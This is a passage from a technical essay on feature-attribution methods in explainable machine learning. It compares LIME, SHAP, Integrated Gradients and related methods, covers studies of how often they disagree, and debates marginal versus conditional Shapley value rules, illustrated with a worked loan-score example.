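Once an analyst has fixed the neighbourhood and the loss, some explanations fit better than others, so the theorem doesn't make all explanations equally good either. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood is futile. That seems right, though the loan score shows this about as well as the theorem does.

### Other lists of settings

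Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, cover 26 methods by concentrating on those that remove variables. Each method combines three choices:

- **How to remove variables.** A method can set them to zero, blur them, average over other values, or train a separate model without them.
- **Which behaviour to explain.** This can be the output for one input, the error on that input, or the error over a whole dataset.
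- **How to summarise the effects.** A method can remove each variable alone, calculate Shapley values, or fit an additive equation, among other options.

The choices are independent, so any combination is possible, and Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new ones. For our applicant, suppose removal means setting a variable to 0 and the behaviour is her score. Three ways of summarizing the same eight scores then give different results. Removing each variable alone gives (4, 2, 3), and Shapley values give (4, 1, 2). An image method called RISE averages the output over the masked copies that keep a variable, which gives (5, 3.5, 4) if all subsets count equally.

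The choice of which model behaviour to explain also connects LIME and SHAP to global methods. A permutation test shuffles one column of a dataset and measures how much the model's error increases. It removes variables in the same way as KernelSHAP but explains a different behaviour and summarises it differently. However, Covert and colleagues treat gradients as infinitesimal changes to the input and leave gradient methods out of their framework, so it unifies the masking methods but doesn't connect them to saliency.

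Sarpong and Commey cover both families with one procedure that has five settings: the value function, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of perturbed inputs, and the conservation rule, which determines what quantity a method passes back through a network's layers. Including this rule lets the procedure cover relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and ask researchers to report these settings alongside their results.

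The path can change the attributions even if the reference stays the same. Each order in the Shapley calculation is a path that changes one variable at a time, and adding up the slopes along it gives the credits for that order. Our applicant's tenure gets 2 points if her income rises first, 0 if her tenure rises first, and 1 on the straight line. With a fixed reference and a continuous model, the Shapley value is the average over all these one-at-a-time paths, while Integrated Gradients uses only the straight line.

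This closely connects a masking method to a gradient method. The taxonomy as a whole connects methods more loosely, because most of them make only some of the five choices. A plain gradient, for example, has no reference, path or conservation rule. The list works well for describing methods, but it does not make them a single procedure.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data or to internal components such as neurons. It proposes treating both kinds of method and feature attribution as one field, since all three rely on perturbations, gradients and linear approximations.

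### Methods that do not fit

Han and colleagues exclude several well-known methods from their framework. They leave out DeepLIFT and relevance propagation because they lack implementation invariance, a property of any method that fits the function alone. They leave out guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM because, according to earlier work, these can produce maps that do not depend on the model they are supposed to explain.

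Heatmaps without signs don't fit either, since an absolute value cannot recover a negative weight. The eight therefore include the signed gradient but not the original saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues, which uses absolute values.

Some of the eight methods also fit the framework awkwardly. It requires the real model and the simple one to take the same inputs, but LIME's simple model takes switches. Han and colleagues write that this is "not true function approximation" when the real model's inputs are continuous. KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input have the same problem. On continuous data, all five fit only if the loss may compare the real model's output at an input with the simple model's output at a set of switches.

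Some of the unification is also true almost by definition. The mean of any list of numbers minimises the squared distance to them, so gradient matching can describe any method that averages slopes as fitting a model. This gives SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients a common description but doesn't reveal much about either. The link between C-LIME and SmoothGrad is more informative, because C-LIME uses only the model's outputs and SmoothGrad only its slopes, and their agreement isn't obvious from their definitions. But C-LIME omits masking, which is central to the version of LIME that most of the literature discusses.

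### Agreement with a limited number of samples

The equivalence between C-LIME and SmoothGrad holds for their averages, but users have a limited number of samples. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how many samples are enough for each method to come close to its average. For d variables, their bound grows with log d for SmoothGrad and with d log d for C-LIME, mainly because each SmoothGrad sample provides a slope for every variable, while each C-LIME sample provides a single output.

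The difference is small for the loan score. With 100 samples and σ at 1, the standard error of tenure's score is 0.2 for SmoothGrad and about 0.36 for C-LIME, so C-LIME needs roughly three times as many samples for the same accuracy. The difference is much larger for images. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and least squares needs at least that many samples to determine a coefficient for each, while SmoothGrad typically uses about 50.

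In experiments, the two methods began to agree at about 100 samples, far fewer than the bounds suggest. Agarwal and colleagues used small neural networks and three datasets, covering simulated points, company bankruptcies and online shopping, with at most 15 variables each. SmoothGrad converged faster than C-LIME. The two methods took longer to agree when the noise was larger or the network was less accurate. These results are encouraging for small tables of continuous data, but they don't show what happens with thousands of variables.

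Two versions of LIME can also behave differently despite having the same limit. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) presents another framework that covers LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, with the sampling distribution as the main setting. The paper points out that LIME gives most of its samples almost no weight, because it usually masks about half of an image's patches and the result is so far from the original. With the default kernel width of 0.25 for images, even a copy with one patch missing has a weight of about one ten-millionth. LIME's penalty on large coefficients then dominates the fit and pushes the explanation towards zero.

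Their alternative builds the weights into the sampling by keeping each variable independently with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²)), then counts all samples equally. With σ = 1, this probability is 0.73. In the loan score, tenure adds 2 points only when income is also present, so its coefficient is 2 × 0.73 = 1.46, the same as LIME's.

Tan and colleagues compared the two versions on 100 photographs. They ran each explanation with ten random seeds and measured the overlap between the top 20 patches in different runs, from 0 for none to 1 for identical lists. At the default width, LIME's overlap was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while the new version was stable after 200 to 400. So methods that share a limit can still give different results at the sample sizes people use.

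However, the result at the default width may be partly trivial. According to the formula, the new version masks a patch about once in 9 million draws. For an image with 40 patches, 400 samples would almost always be 400 copies of the original and so give the same explanation every time, though the experiment may have measured distance differently from the formula. At larger widths, where masking is common, the new version still needed fewer samples than LIME to reach the same stability.

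### Choosing a method

Han and colleagues tested their framework on models that predict life expectancy from 20 variables and repayment of home equity credit from 24. On 100 test points, they compared each method's explanations from standard software with those from their own fits. The two were very similar, as expected from the mathematics. The methods also formed two groups. SmoothGrad resembled the plain gradient, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input resembled one another. The second group includes both masking and gradient methods, so the methods divide by whether they measure sensitivity or contribution, not by how they compute their scores.

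In another experiment, they changed the variables that each method ranked lowest, assuming that if the ranking was good, the output should barely change. The contribution methods did best when they set these variables to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added noise. Methods therefore score better on this test when they share its settings.

They base their advice on choosing a method on a principle they call model recovery, which says that if the real model is itself a weighted sum, an explanation should return its weights. With continuous inputs, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the variable's value. An experiment with linear regression confirmed this pattern. For continuous data, they therefore recommend the three methods that return the weights, or Integrated Gradients and gradient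 × input without the final multiplication. For variables that take only two values, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. They find none of the eight methods suitable for other discrete variables and suggest designing a new one.

The principle favours sensitivity over contribution without a supporting argument. In a weighted sum, a variable's weight times its value is its contribution relative to zero, so the five methods that fail correctly measure contribution instead of sensitivity. For our applicant, Integrated Gradients without the multiplication gives the average slopes (2, 1, 2). These add up to 5, so a loan officer could no longer use them to account for the 7 points.

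Han and colleagues also give more useful advice, which is to choose the neighbourhood to suit the situation. Our applicant needs one that covers small changes around her present savings, while the loan officer needs one that reaches as far as the average applicant.

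## How far the methods disagree on the same model

Users can choose a neighbourhood that suits the situation only if they know what each method measures. Many people instead run several methods on the same prediction and hope that the results match. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often the results disagree and what people do when that happens.

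In interviews, 22 of 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies said they almost always use more than one method to understand a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All 25 used methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients at work.

The interviewees typically look at the 5 to 10 variables with the largest scores. Of the 25 interviewees, 21 see a disagreement if two explanations list different top variables, 19 if shared variables have different signs, and 18 if the variables are in a different order. Sixteen also compare particular pairs, such as whether salary matters more than credit score. One recalled two explanations that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted towards or against a loan denial.

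Nearly all of them (24) thought that the numbers were not comparable, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. But they still wanted the methods to agree on which variables matter most. This is too much to expect, since SHAP ranks the loan applicant's savings first and the plain gradient ranks them last, and both describe the formula correctly.

### Six measures of agreement

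Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' answers into six measures. Four compare only the top k variables of each explanation, and the other two can cover all the variables. The table shows the results for the applicant's plain gradient, (0, 2, 3), and her SHAP values, (4, 1, 2), with k set to 2. The gradient's top two variables are income and tenure, and SHAP's are savings and income.

| Measure | What it counts | Gradient and SHAP |
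|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k that is on both lists | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement | share on both lists in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | share on both lists with the same sign | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement | share on both lists with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | similarity of the two full orders, from −1 to 1 | −0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of all pairs of variables in the same order | 1/3 |

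Income is the only variable on both lists, first on one and second on the other. Tenure and income are the only pair that both methods put in the same order. The ranks of the three variables differ by 2, 1 and 1 places, so the standard formula gives a rank correlation of 1 − 6 × (2² + 1² + 1²) / (3 × 8) = −0.5.

Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.5 or any of the other measures is below 0.75. The applicant's two explanations are below these thresholds on all six measures.

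All six measures ignore the size of the scores. Removing one variable at a time gives the applicant (4, 2, 3), which agrees perfectly with SHAP on every measure, although it gives tenure twice the score that SHAP does. Rank agreement can also make similar lists look completely different. If two methods' 11-word lists match except that one has an extra word at the top, which pushes the rest down one place, the lists share 10 words but their rank agreement is 0.

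### Tables, text and images

The researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They used two tables (the COMPAS reoffending data with 7 variables and the German Credit data with 20), news texts classified by an LSTM, and 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012 classified by ResNet-18, a standard image network. For methods that need samples, they used either enough that adding more barely changed the explanations or far more than is usually recommended, so random variation is unlikely to account for much of the disagreement.

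For the COMPAS models, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but each method in the first pair disagreed with both methods in the second. Han and colleagues found the same division between sensitivity and contribution on other data, although two of the researchers worked on both studies. Agreement also varied greatly from one defendant to another. For a neural network, 14 of the 15 possible pairs of the six methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants.

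Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures, but chance probably explains part of this, because the researchers compared the top 5 of only 7 variables. Two lists drawn at random would share about 3.6 of their 5 variables on average, which is a feature agreement of 0.71. Their pairwise rank agreement would average 0.5, but their rank agreement would average only 0.14.

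Disagreement for neural networks was similar to that for logistic regression, or stronger. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a more complex model is harder to approximate, so different methods are more likely to make different errors. This may be true, but methods can also disagree when none of them is wrong, because sensitivity and contribution can rank variables differently even in a plain weighted sum. In further tests with up to 128 variables, disagreement did not change drastically with the number of variables, although LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much less with the other methods on the largest table.

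Agreement was lower on text. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text, and found a rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Random lists would score about 0.02. Gradient methods agreed more with one another than with the masking methods. For example, the plain gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top words. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods averaged 0.273, and KernelSHAP's averaged 0.113.

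Neely and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, had already found that LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two variants of SHAP disagree on text. They compared the methods' full rankings of the words to test whether agreement between methods is a suitable way to evaluate an explanation, as researchers assume when they treat one method as the standard for another.

For images, agreement depended on which methods the researchers compared. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a rank agreement of 0.85. The patches came from PASCAL's outlines of objects, so each photograph probably had few patches to rank, which makes agreement easier. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001, and the other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly.

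Krishna and colleagues take this as a sign that agreement may depend on the level of detail. However, they changed the methods as well as the level of detail, so either could explain the difference in agreement. A fairer test would add up the pixel scores within each patch and then compare all six methods on the same patches.

### How people choose between conflicting explanations

The researchers also ran an online study with 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. About half had taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network and chose which explanation in each pair to rely on. Participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. The researchers had picked pairs that disagreed strongly, so this figure does not estimate how common disagreement is.

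Faced with a disagreement, participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient × input 7% of the time. In 38% of cases, they said it depended. Their most common reasons for choosing a method were these:

- The method had a better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33%).
- The explanation was closer to their intuition (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are better for tables (23%).

Choosing by intuition seems the most worrying, because people often use explanations to find out whether a model is doing something unexpected. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might reveal bias in the data. Someone who chose the more intuitive explanation would have dismissed this possible sign of bias.

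Fourteen participants said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no clear way to decide, and two would measure how faithful each explanation was to the model. The paper's much-quoted figure that 86% of practitioners use ad hoc rules or don't know what to do is therefore based on 12 of these 14 people.

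One of the participants who said "it depends" probably gave the best answer. They would choose based on whether the aim was to compare the defendant with a baseline or to understand how the model behaves on inputs very close to the defendant's.

### A credit-risk model and language models

More recently, Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a model to predict defaults from 32,581 loan applications, then used SHAP and LIME to rank its 17 input variables by average importance. The two top-ten lists shared 8 variables. Random lists would share about 6 on average, and 8 or more about one time in twenty, so the methods probably agree to some extent on which variables matter.

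The two methods agreed less on the order of the variables. Pratama and Tseng measured this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For the 8 shared variables it was 0.43, so 20 of the 28 pairs were in the same order. With so few variables, the result is not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The methods' top-three lists shared only one variable. Owning a home outright, which LIME ranked first, was eleventh in SHAP's ranking.

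These rankings are averages over 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME, so some of the difference may come from the applicants rather than the methods. The methods could also differ on home ownership because they make different comparisons. If few applicants own their homes outright, SHAP compares a typical non-owner with a background of mostly other non-owners, so it gives the variable little credit. LIME's coefficient can instead compare non-owners directly with owners, which would show the full effect.

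The disagreement mattered in practice because the system averaged the two sets of scores and passed the top four variables to a small language model, which wrote an explanation for the loan officer. Pratama and Tseng acknowledge that averaging two conflicting rankings does not produce a consensus. They would have preferred to combine the sets of variables on which the methods agreed.

The recent evidence on language models is less direct. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 methods that attribute a model's behaviour to its training examples rather than to the words in its input. Methods of the same type, such as those based on gradients or on shared wording, agreed closely, but methods of different types were not interchangeable. This resembles the pattern for input variables, but it doesn't show how much SHAP and Integrated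 Gradients would disagree about a prompt.

### Repeated runs and different models

Disagreement between methods is easy to confuse with two other problems. A single method can give different results when run twice on the same model, or when applied to two models that predict equally well.

The differences between repeated runs come from random sampling, so they shrink as the number of samples grows. Some methods give the same result on every run. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, ran TreeSHAP ten times on the same input and got the same values each time.

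More samples cannot remove the differences between two models' explanations, because the explanations describe different functions. Suppose a second lender uses the formula 3 × savings + income. Our applicant again scores 7, but SHAP now gives (6, 0, 1) instead of (4, 1, 2). Both explanations are correct, and they differ because the second lender ignores tenure.

Thackshanaramana measured how common this is on 24 datasets, using four kinds of tree-based model and logistic regression. He compared SHAP rankings only for cases where all five models predicted the same class. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. For COMPAS defendants whom a tree model and logistic regression both rated high risk, the main variable was prior convictions in the tree model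 and age in logistic regression.

He concludes that the type of model largely determines the explanation. Some of the gap may instead come from his use of TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, which can represent absent variables differently. When he used LIME for all the models on five of the datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. He attributes this to LIME's linear equations, but using the same method for every model may also have narrowed it. The models also agreed only on the class, not on the score that SHAP divides up.

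A follow-up experiment included neural networks.

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Network and network | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Network and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Two neural networks agreed barely more than a network and a tree model did, so the type of model is only part of the explanation. In another test, which Thackshanaramana regards as his clearest evidence, he trained pairs of XGBoost models (boosted trees) on the same data with different random seeds, and their SHAP rankings matched perfectly. But by default XGBoost doesn't sample rows or columns at random, so changing the seed probably produces the same model.

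*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports similar variation in a language model. The researchers made ten variants of the model by adding a little noise to its weights, then ranked the words of test sentences by attention in each. The variants' rankings had an average correlation of 0.637. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights less and made only 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs unstable. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and it concerns attention, which is itself a questionable explanation.

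The choice of method can determine which model appears more stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much each network's heatmaps from before fine-tuning overlapped with those from after. With LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, another variant, DenseNet201 was the most stable, with 0.690 against 0.643 for InceptionV3. ResNet50V2 was the least stable with both methods.

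Elangovan and Ting don't think the methods have to agree, but they ask researchers who call a model's explanations stable to name the method or test several. This is sensible, since reporting only LayerCAM would make InceptionV3 look better than it does overall. However, a stable heatmap is not always desirable. If fine-tuning makes the network use different parts of the image, an accurate explanation should change too.

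### What disagreement means

Krishna and colleagues warn that when methods disagree, people who cannot tell which explanation to believe may rely on a misleading one to decide whether to deploy a model. Disagreement also makes it easier to mislead others. For example, a lender accused of discrimination could try several methods and publish the explanation that gives race the lowest score.

Sarpong and Commey, by contrast, consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. On this view, scores of 0 and 4 for the applicant's savings do not contradict each other, since the 0 is a slope and the 4 is a share of her 7 points.

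This explains the results for tables well, but it doesn't fully explain those for text. KernelSHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input all measure contribution, yet KernelSHAP's average correlation with the other five methods was only 0.113. If it had a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other three contribution methods, its correlation with the two sensitivity methods would have to average about −0.9, which is hard to believe. So the contribution methods must have disagreed with each other as well. Their references may be the reason, because deleting a word and replacing its embedding with zeros represent its absence differently.

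Disagreement is much more informative when the methods' settings match. With the same reference, the same variables and enough samples, each kind of disagreement has a limited set of causes:

- If KernelSHAP differs from an exact calculation of the same Shapley values, the estimate is wrong.
- If gradient × input differs from Integrated Gradients, the model's slopes change between the reference and the input, as they do for our applicant.
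- If Integrated Gradients differs from SHAP, the model combines variables in a way that the two methods divide differently, as with tenure² × income.

A low correlation between two methods with their default settings could come from any of these causes, or from the methods using different references. The published averages therefore show that the methods are not interchangeable, but not that they describe the model wrongly.

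Still, Krishna and colleagues are right to worry about how people use the methods. A loan officer who sees two charts labelled "feature importance" cannot tell that one shows slopes and the other shows shares of the score. Even when methods agree, they can be wrong, because methods that mask the same patches in the same way can make the same mistake, and only tests with known answers can show whether they are right.

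### Training models to agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, propose changing the model so that the methods agree. They add a penalty for disagreement during training, so the network minimises

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

The disagreement term compares a network's plain gradient with its Integrated Gradients, and is small when the two methods' scores and ranks are both highly correlated. The setting λ determines how much agreement counts relative to accuracy.

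They tested this on three tables with 6 or 7 variables each, covering bank marketing, Californian house prices and electricity. With λ at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients on the housing data rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. On the electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three tables.

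The methods might agree only because their explanations have become meaningless. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random variables to the data and counted how often one of them appeared among the five most important. The rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on the electricity data, and from 43.1% to less than 1% for SmoothGrad on the bank data. The explanations still contained some information, although ignoring random noise is a low standard.

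The training also made the networks more nearly linear, as expected, since the plain gradient matches the average gradient along a path if the slopes are the same everywhere. But linearity alone was not enough. When the researchers made networks more linear with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, agreement hardly improved.

In the loan example, the applicant's gradient is (0, 2, 3), and her average slopes along the path from the reference to her inputs are (2, 1, 2). To make these match, the lender would have to reward savings at the same rate however large they are, and drop the interaction between tenure and income. If applicants with very large savings are no safer than those with moderate savings, the new model would be easier to explain but worse at predicting who repays.

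This trade may be worthwhile for a lender who is building a new model and would accept slightly lower accuracy for a simpler one, but it doesn't help anyone who has to explain a model already in use. Schwarzschild and colleagues also suggest using agreement between methods as a sanity check, but it is a weaker check on a network trained to produce that agreement. They acknowledge that more agreement doesn't by itself make a model more interpretable, and that they haven't tested whether people make better decisions with such models.

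## First point of dispute: what an absent variable is replaced by

A variable's contribution depends on the reference. If the reference is an applicant with 0 on all three variables, the loan applicant's savings contributed 4 of her 7 points.

Suppose the lender instead compares her with someone who has savings of 1 and average tenure and income. The reference is then (1, 0, 0), which scores 4, so there are 3 points to explain. Savings above 1 add no points, so her savings of 2 get a Shapley value of 0. Tenure still gets 1 point and income 2. Integrated Gradients also gives (0, 1, 2), because the straight line from the new reference to the applicant stays where the savings term is flat.

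The plain gradient is still (0, 2, 3) because it doesn't use a reference. All three methods now rank income first, tenure second and savings last, and the rank correlation between the gradient and SHAP has risen from −0.5 to 1. Only the reference changed, so the earlier conflict over savings came from the reference. The sizes still differ because the gradient counts the interaction twice.

### What the usual references mean

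The table explains the references that Sarpong and Commey list as common.

| Reference | What the input is compared with | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | whatever zero stands for, such as an average applicant, an applicant with no money, or a black image | zero may be an ordinary value or an impossible one |
| Population mean | one average case | nobody may resemble it, especially if some variables are yes or no |
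| Training examples | many real cases, with the results averaged | the average may mix very different comparisons |
| Blurred image | the same picture without its fine detail | colour and rough shape get little credit |

Comparing the applicant with the average person can give a different result from comparing her with everyone and averaging the results. Suppose savings follow a normal distribution and the three variables are unrelated. An applicant with average values scores 0, but the average score across the population is about −0.33, because lower savings always reduce the score, while higher savings stop raising it once they reach 1. With the whole population as the reference, SHAP therefore gives the applicant's savings 4.33 points instead of 4.

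An analyst can also choose a reference to suit the person who will read the explanation. For someone refused a loan, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a reference that matches her on everything she cannot change, such as her age. Those variables then get no credit, and the explanation covers only what she could change. If our applicant could not change her tenure, the reference would be (0, 1, 0) and the Shapley values would be (4, 0, 3). Income gets all of the 2 points it previously shared with tenure. Sundararajan and Najmi admit that this gives people more to think about when they choose the reference and read the result.

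For images, the reference can determine which pixels can get credit. With Integrated Gradients, as with gradient × input, a pixel that equals its reference value always scores 0. A black reference therefore gives no credit to a black ball on a white background, and a white reference gives none to the background. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines this choice for image classifiers and connects it to the broader problem of what it means for a feature to be missing.

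Even with the same reference, two methods can run the model on very different inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that with a black reference, Integrated Gradients uses only darker and lighter copies of the photograph, while the Shapley calculation uses images that mix black pixels with the photograph's own. They consider the mixed images less realistic.

### The marginal and conditional rules

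When the reference is a population, the analyst must also decide which members of it supply the missing values. The two main rules are

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

S is the set of known variables, x_S is the applicant's values for them, and X_R is the values of the remaining variables for someone drawn at random. E is the average over many draws. The marginal rule draws this person from the whole population, while the conditional rule draws only from people who share the applicant's known values.

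If we know only that the applicant's income is 1, the marginal rule fills in savings and tenure from people of all incomes. The conditional rule fills them in from people with an income of 1, who may well have more savings than average. The two rules agree if the variables are independent. Many papers call the marginal rule interventional or off-manifold, and the conditional rule observational or on-manifold. The manifold is the part of the input space where real data lie.

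A second example shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose savings are either 0 or 2, with equal chance, and the lender also records a fourth variable, deposits, which always equals savings. The formula does not use deposits. Savings and deposits are unrelated to tenure and income, so we can look at the savings term alone. This term, 4 × min(savings, 1), is 0 for half of the applicants and 4 for the other half, so its average is 2. Our applicant's savings term is 4, which is 2 points above average.

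| Variables known | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 2 | 2 |
| savings | 4 | 4 |
| deposits | 2 | 4 |
| both | 4 | 4 |

The rules differ only when deposits are known and savings are not. Under the marginal rule, savings could still be 0 or 2, so the average is 2. Under the conditional rule, savings must be 2 given that deposits are 2, so the value is 4.

Two variables can be added in two orders, and the attributions average over both. Under the marginal rule, savings add 2 points whether they come first or second, so savings get 2 and deposits get 0. Under the conditional rule, whichever variable comes first adds 2 points and the other adds nothing, so savings and deposits get 1 each. The attributions add up to 2 under both rules.

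### The argument for the marginal rule

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a simpler version of this example to argue that the conditional rule is wrong. They draw on the study of causes, where observing that a variable has a value differs from setting it to that value. If we observe that someone has deposits of 2, we learn that her savings are also 2, but typing 2 into the deposits field of the lender's program does not change the savings field. They argue that an explanation of the program should describe the effect of setting its inputs, so the other inputs should keep their usual distribution, as they do under the marginal rule.

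Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real features from the numbers that go into the program, so they don't have to say whether savings cause deposits or the reverse. They assume only that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule and used the marginal rule as an approximation because it is easier to compute. Contrary to the usual account, Janzing and colleagues think the marginal rule is the correct one, and that researchers who try to improve the approximation by estimating the conditional rule more accurately make it worse.

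Sundararajan and Najmi add the practical objection that when measurements are precise, often nobody else in the data shares the applicant's exact savings, tenure or income. Knowing any one of these values leaves only the applicant, so whichever variable comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives every variable the same amount, whatever the model does. The analyst can instead include people with similar values, but has to decide how similar they must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi got different attributions with different cutoffs.

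They also trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only 3 of the 10 variables, but the conditional rule gave nonzero scores to the other 7. They warn that if a fairness rule forbids a model from using a variable, this kind of explanation could make it look as if the model uses that variable when it does not.

They propose calculating Shapley values with a single reference input. They prove that this is the only method that satisfies a set of axioms about the model, rather than about the value function. One of these axioms says that a variable the model ignores must get 0. The proof addresses part of their complaint that SHAP's uniqueness result is meaningless, but the user still has to choose the reference input.

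### The argument for the conditional rule

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, by Aas, Jullum and Løland, starts from the idea that v(S) is supposed to represent the model's output when we know only the variables in S. The conditional average is the guess at that output with the smallest expected squared error. If we know our applicant has deposits of 2, it would be odd to guess 2 for her savings term when everyone with such deposits gets 4. Covert and colleagues also argue that only the conditional rule is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

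The other main argument is that the marginal rule runs the model on inputs that could never occur. In our example, it needs the score of someone with savings of 0 and deposits of 2. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show the same problem with a handwritten digit. The marginal rule keeps some of its pixels and takes the rest from other digits, producing a jumble that nobody would write. A neural network hasn't been trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be meaningless, and explanations that rely on those outputs can mislead.

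Frye and colleagues also point out that models can agree on all real data and still get different marginal explanations. Suppose the lender adds the term 10 × (savings − deposits) to the formula. Savings and deposits are equal for real applicants, so the term is 0 and no score changes. But the marginal rule pairs our applicant's savings of 2 with deposits that average 1, which adds 10 points, and pairs her deposits with savings that average 1, which subtracts 10. Savings now get 12 points and deposits get −10, while the conditional rule still gives 1 to each. The marginal numbers would be useless to a loan officer, though a defender of the marginal rule can reply that they correctly describe the new formula.

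The choice matters when explaining real predictions. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank transactions. For two variables that were almost unrelated to the others, KernelSHAP's marginal values were close to the conditional estimates, but for two that were strongly related to others, the values were very different. Aas and colleagues then sorted related variables into 12 groups and added up the scores in each. For one customer, the group that raised the risk of default most under the conditional rule lowered it most under the marginal rule. Nobody knows the correct explanation for that customer, so we can't tell from this case which rule is better.

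### Tests that assume their own answer

Both sides cite experiments, but most of these are designed around the rule they are meant to support. Aas and colleagues used simulated data, for which they could calculate the "true" Shapley values. With three normally distributed variables and a linear model, KernelSHAP did well when the variables were independent, but all of their methods were more accurate once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With ten variables from a skewed distribution, KernelSHAP's average error was 1.182, compared with 0.199 for their best method. But they defined the true values by the conditional rule, so it is not surprising that methods designed to estimate that rule came closer.

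Janzing and colleagues made the opposite assumption. They explained linear models and took each variable's correct contribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. The marginal values came closer to this answer, but for a linear model that formula is exactly the marginal Shapley value.

Frye and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which they knew the correct explanation from how they had created the data. Each ordinary data point had 20 variables, all noisy readings of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the outliers, which made up 1% of the data, the first five variables followed the opposite number. A tree-based detector identified every outlier. The researchers counted an explanation as right if it gave those five variables the five largest scores.

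With the marginal rule, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was almost no noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Far fewer were wrong with the conditional rule. The marginal rule failed because combining a point whose hidden number is 0 with one whose hidden number is 1 creates a new outlier, which is what the detector is meant to find.

This is good evidence against the marginal rule for a model built to detect unusual combinations. The evidence is weaker for other models, such as the loan score, whose formula is well defined for every combination of savings and deposits, including those that never occur.

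The conditional rule is also harder to apply, because the analyst has to estimate how the variables depend on one another. Aas and colleagues tried both assuming a normal distribution and weighting training examples by their similarity to the person whose prediction is being explained. The weighting has a width, much like LIME's. As the width grows, the examples' weights become equal and the result approaches KernelSHAP's. An analyst who avoids impossible inputs in this way therefore has another setting to choose, and a poor estimate can also distort the explanation.

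### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither rule is right in general. They call the marginal rule "true to the model" because it credits only variables the model uses, and the conditional rule "true to the data" because it also credits variables that carry the same information.

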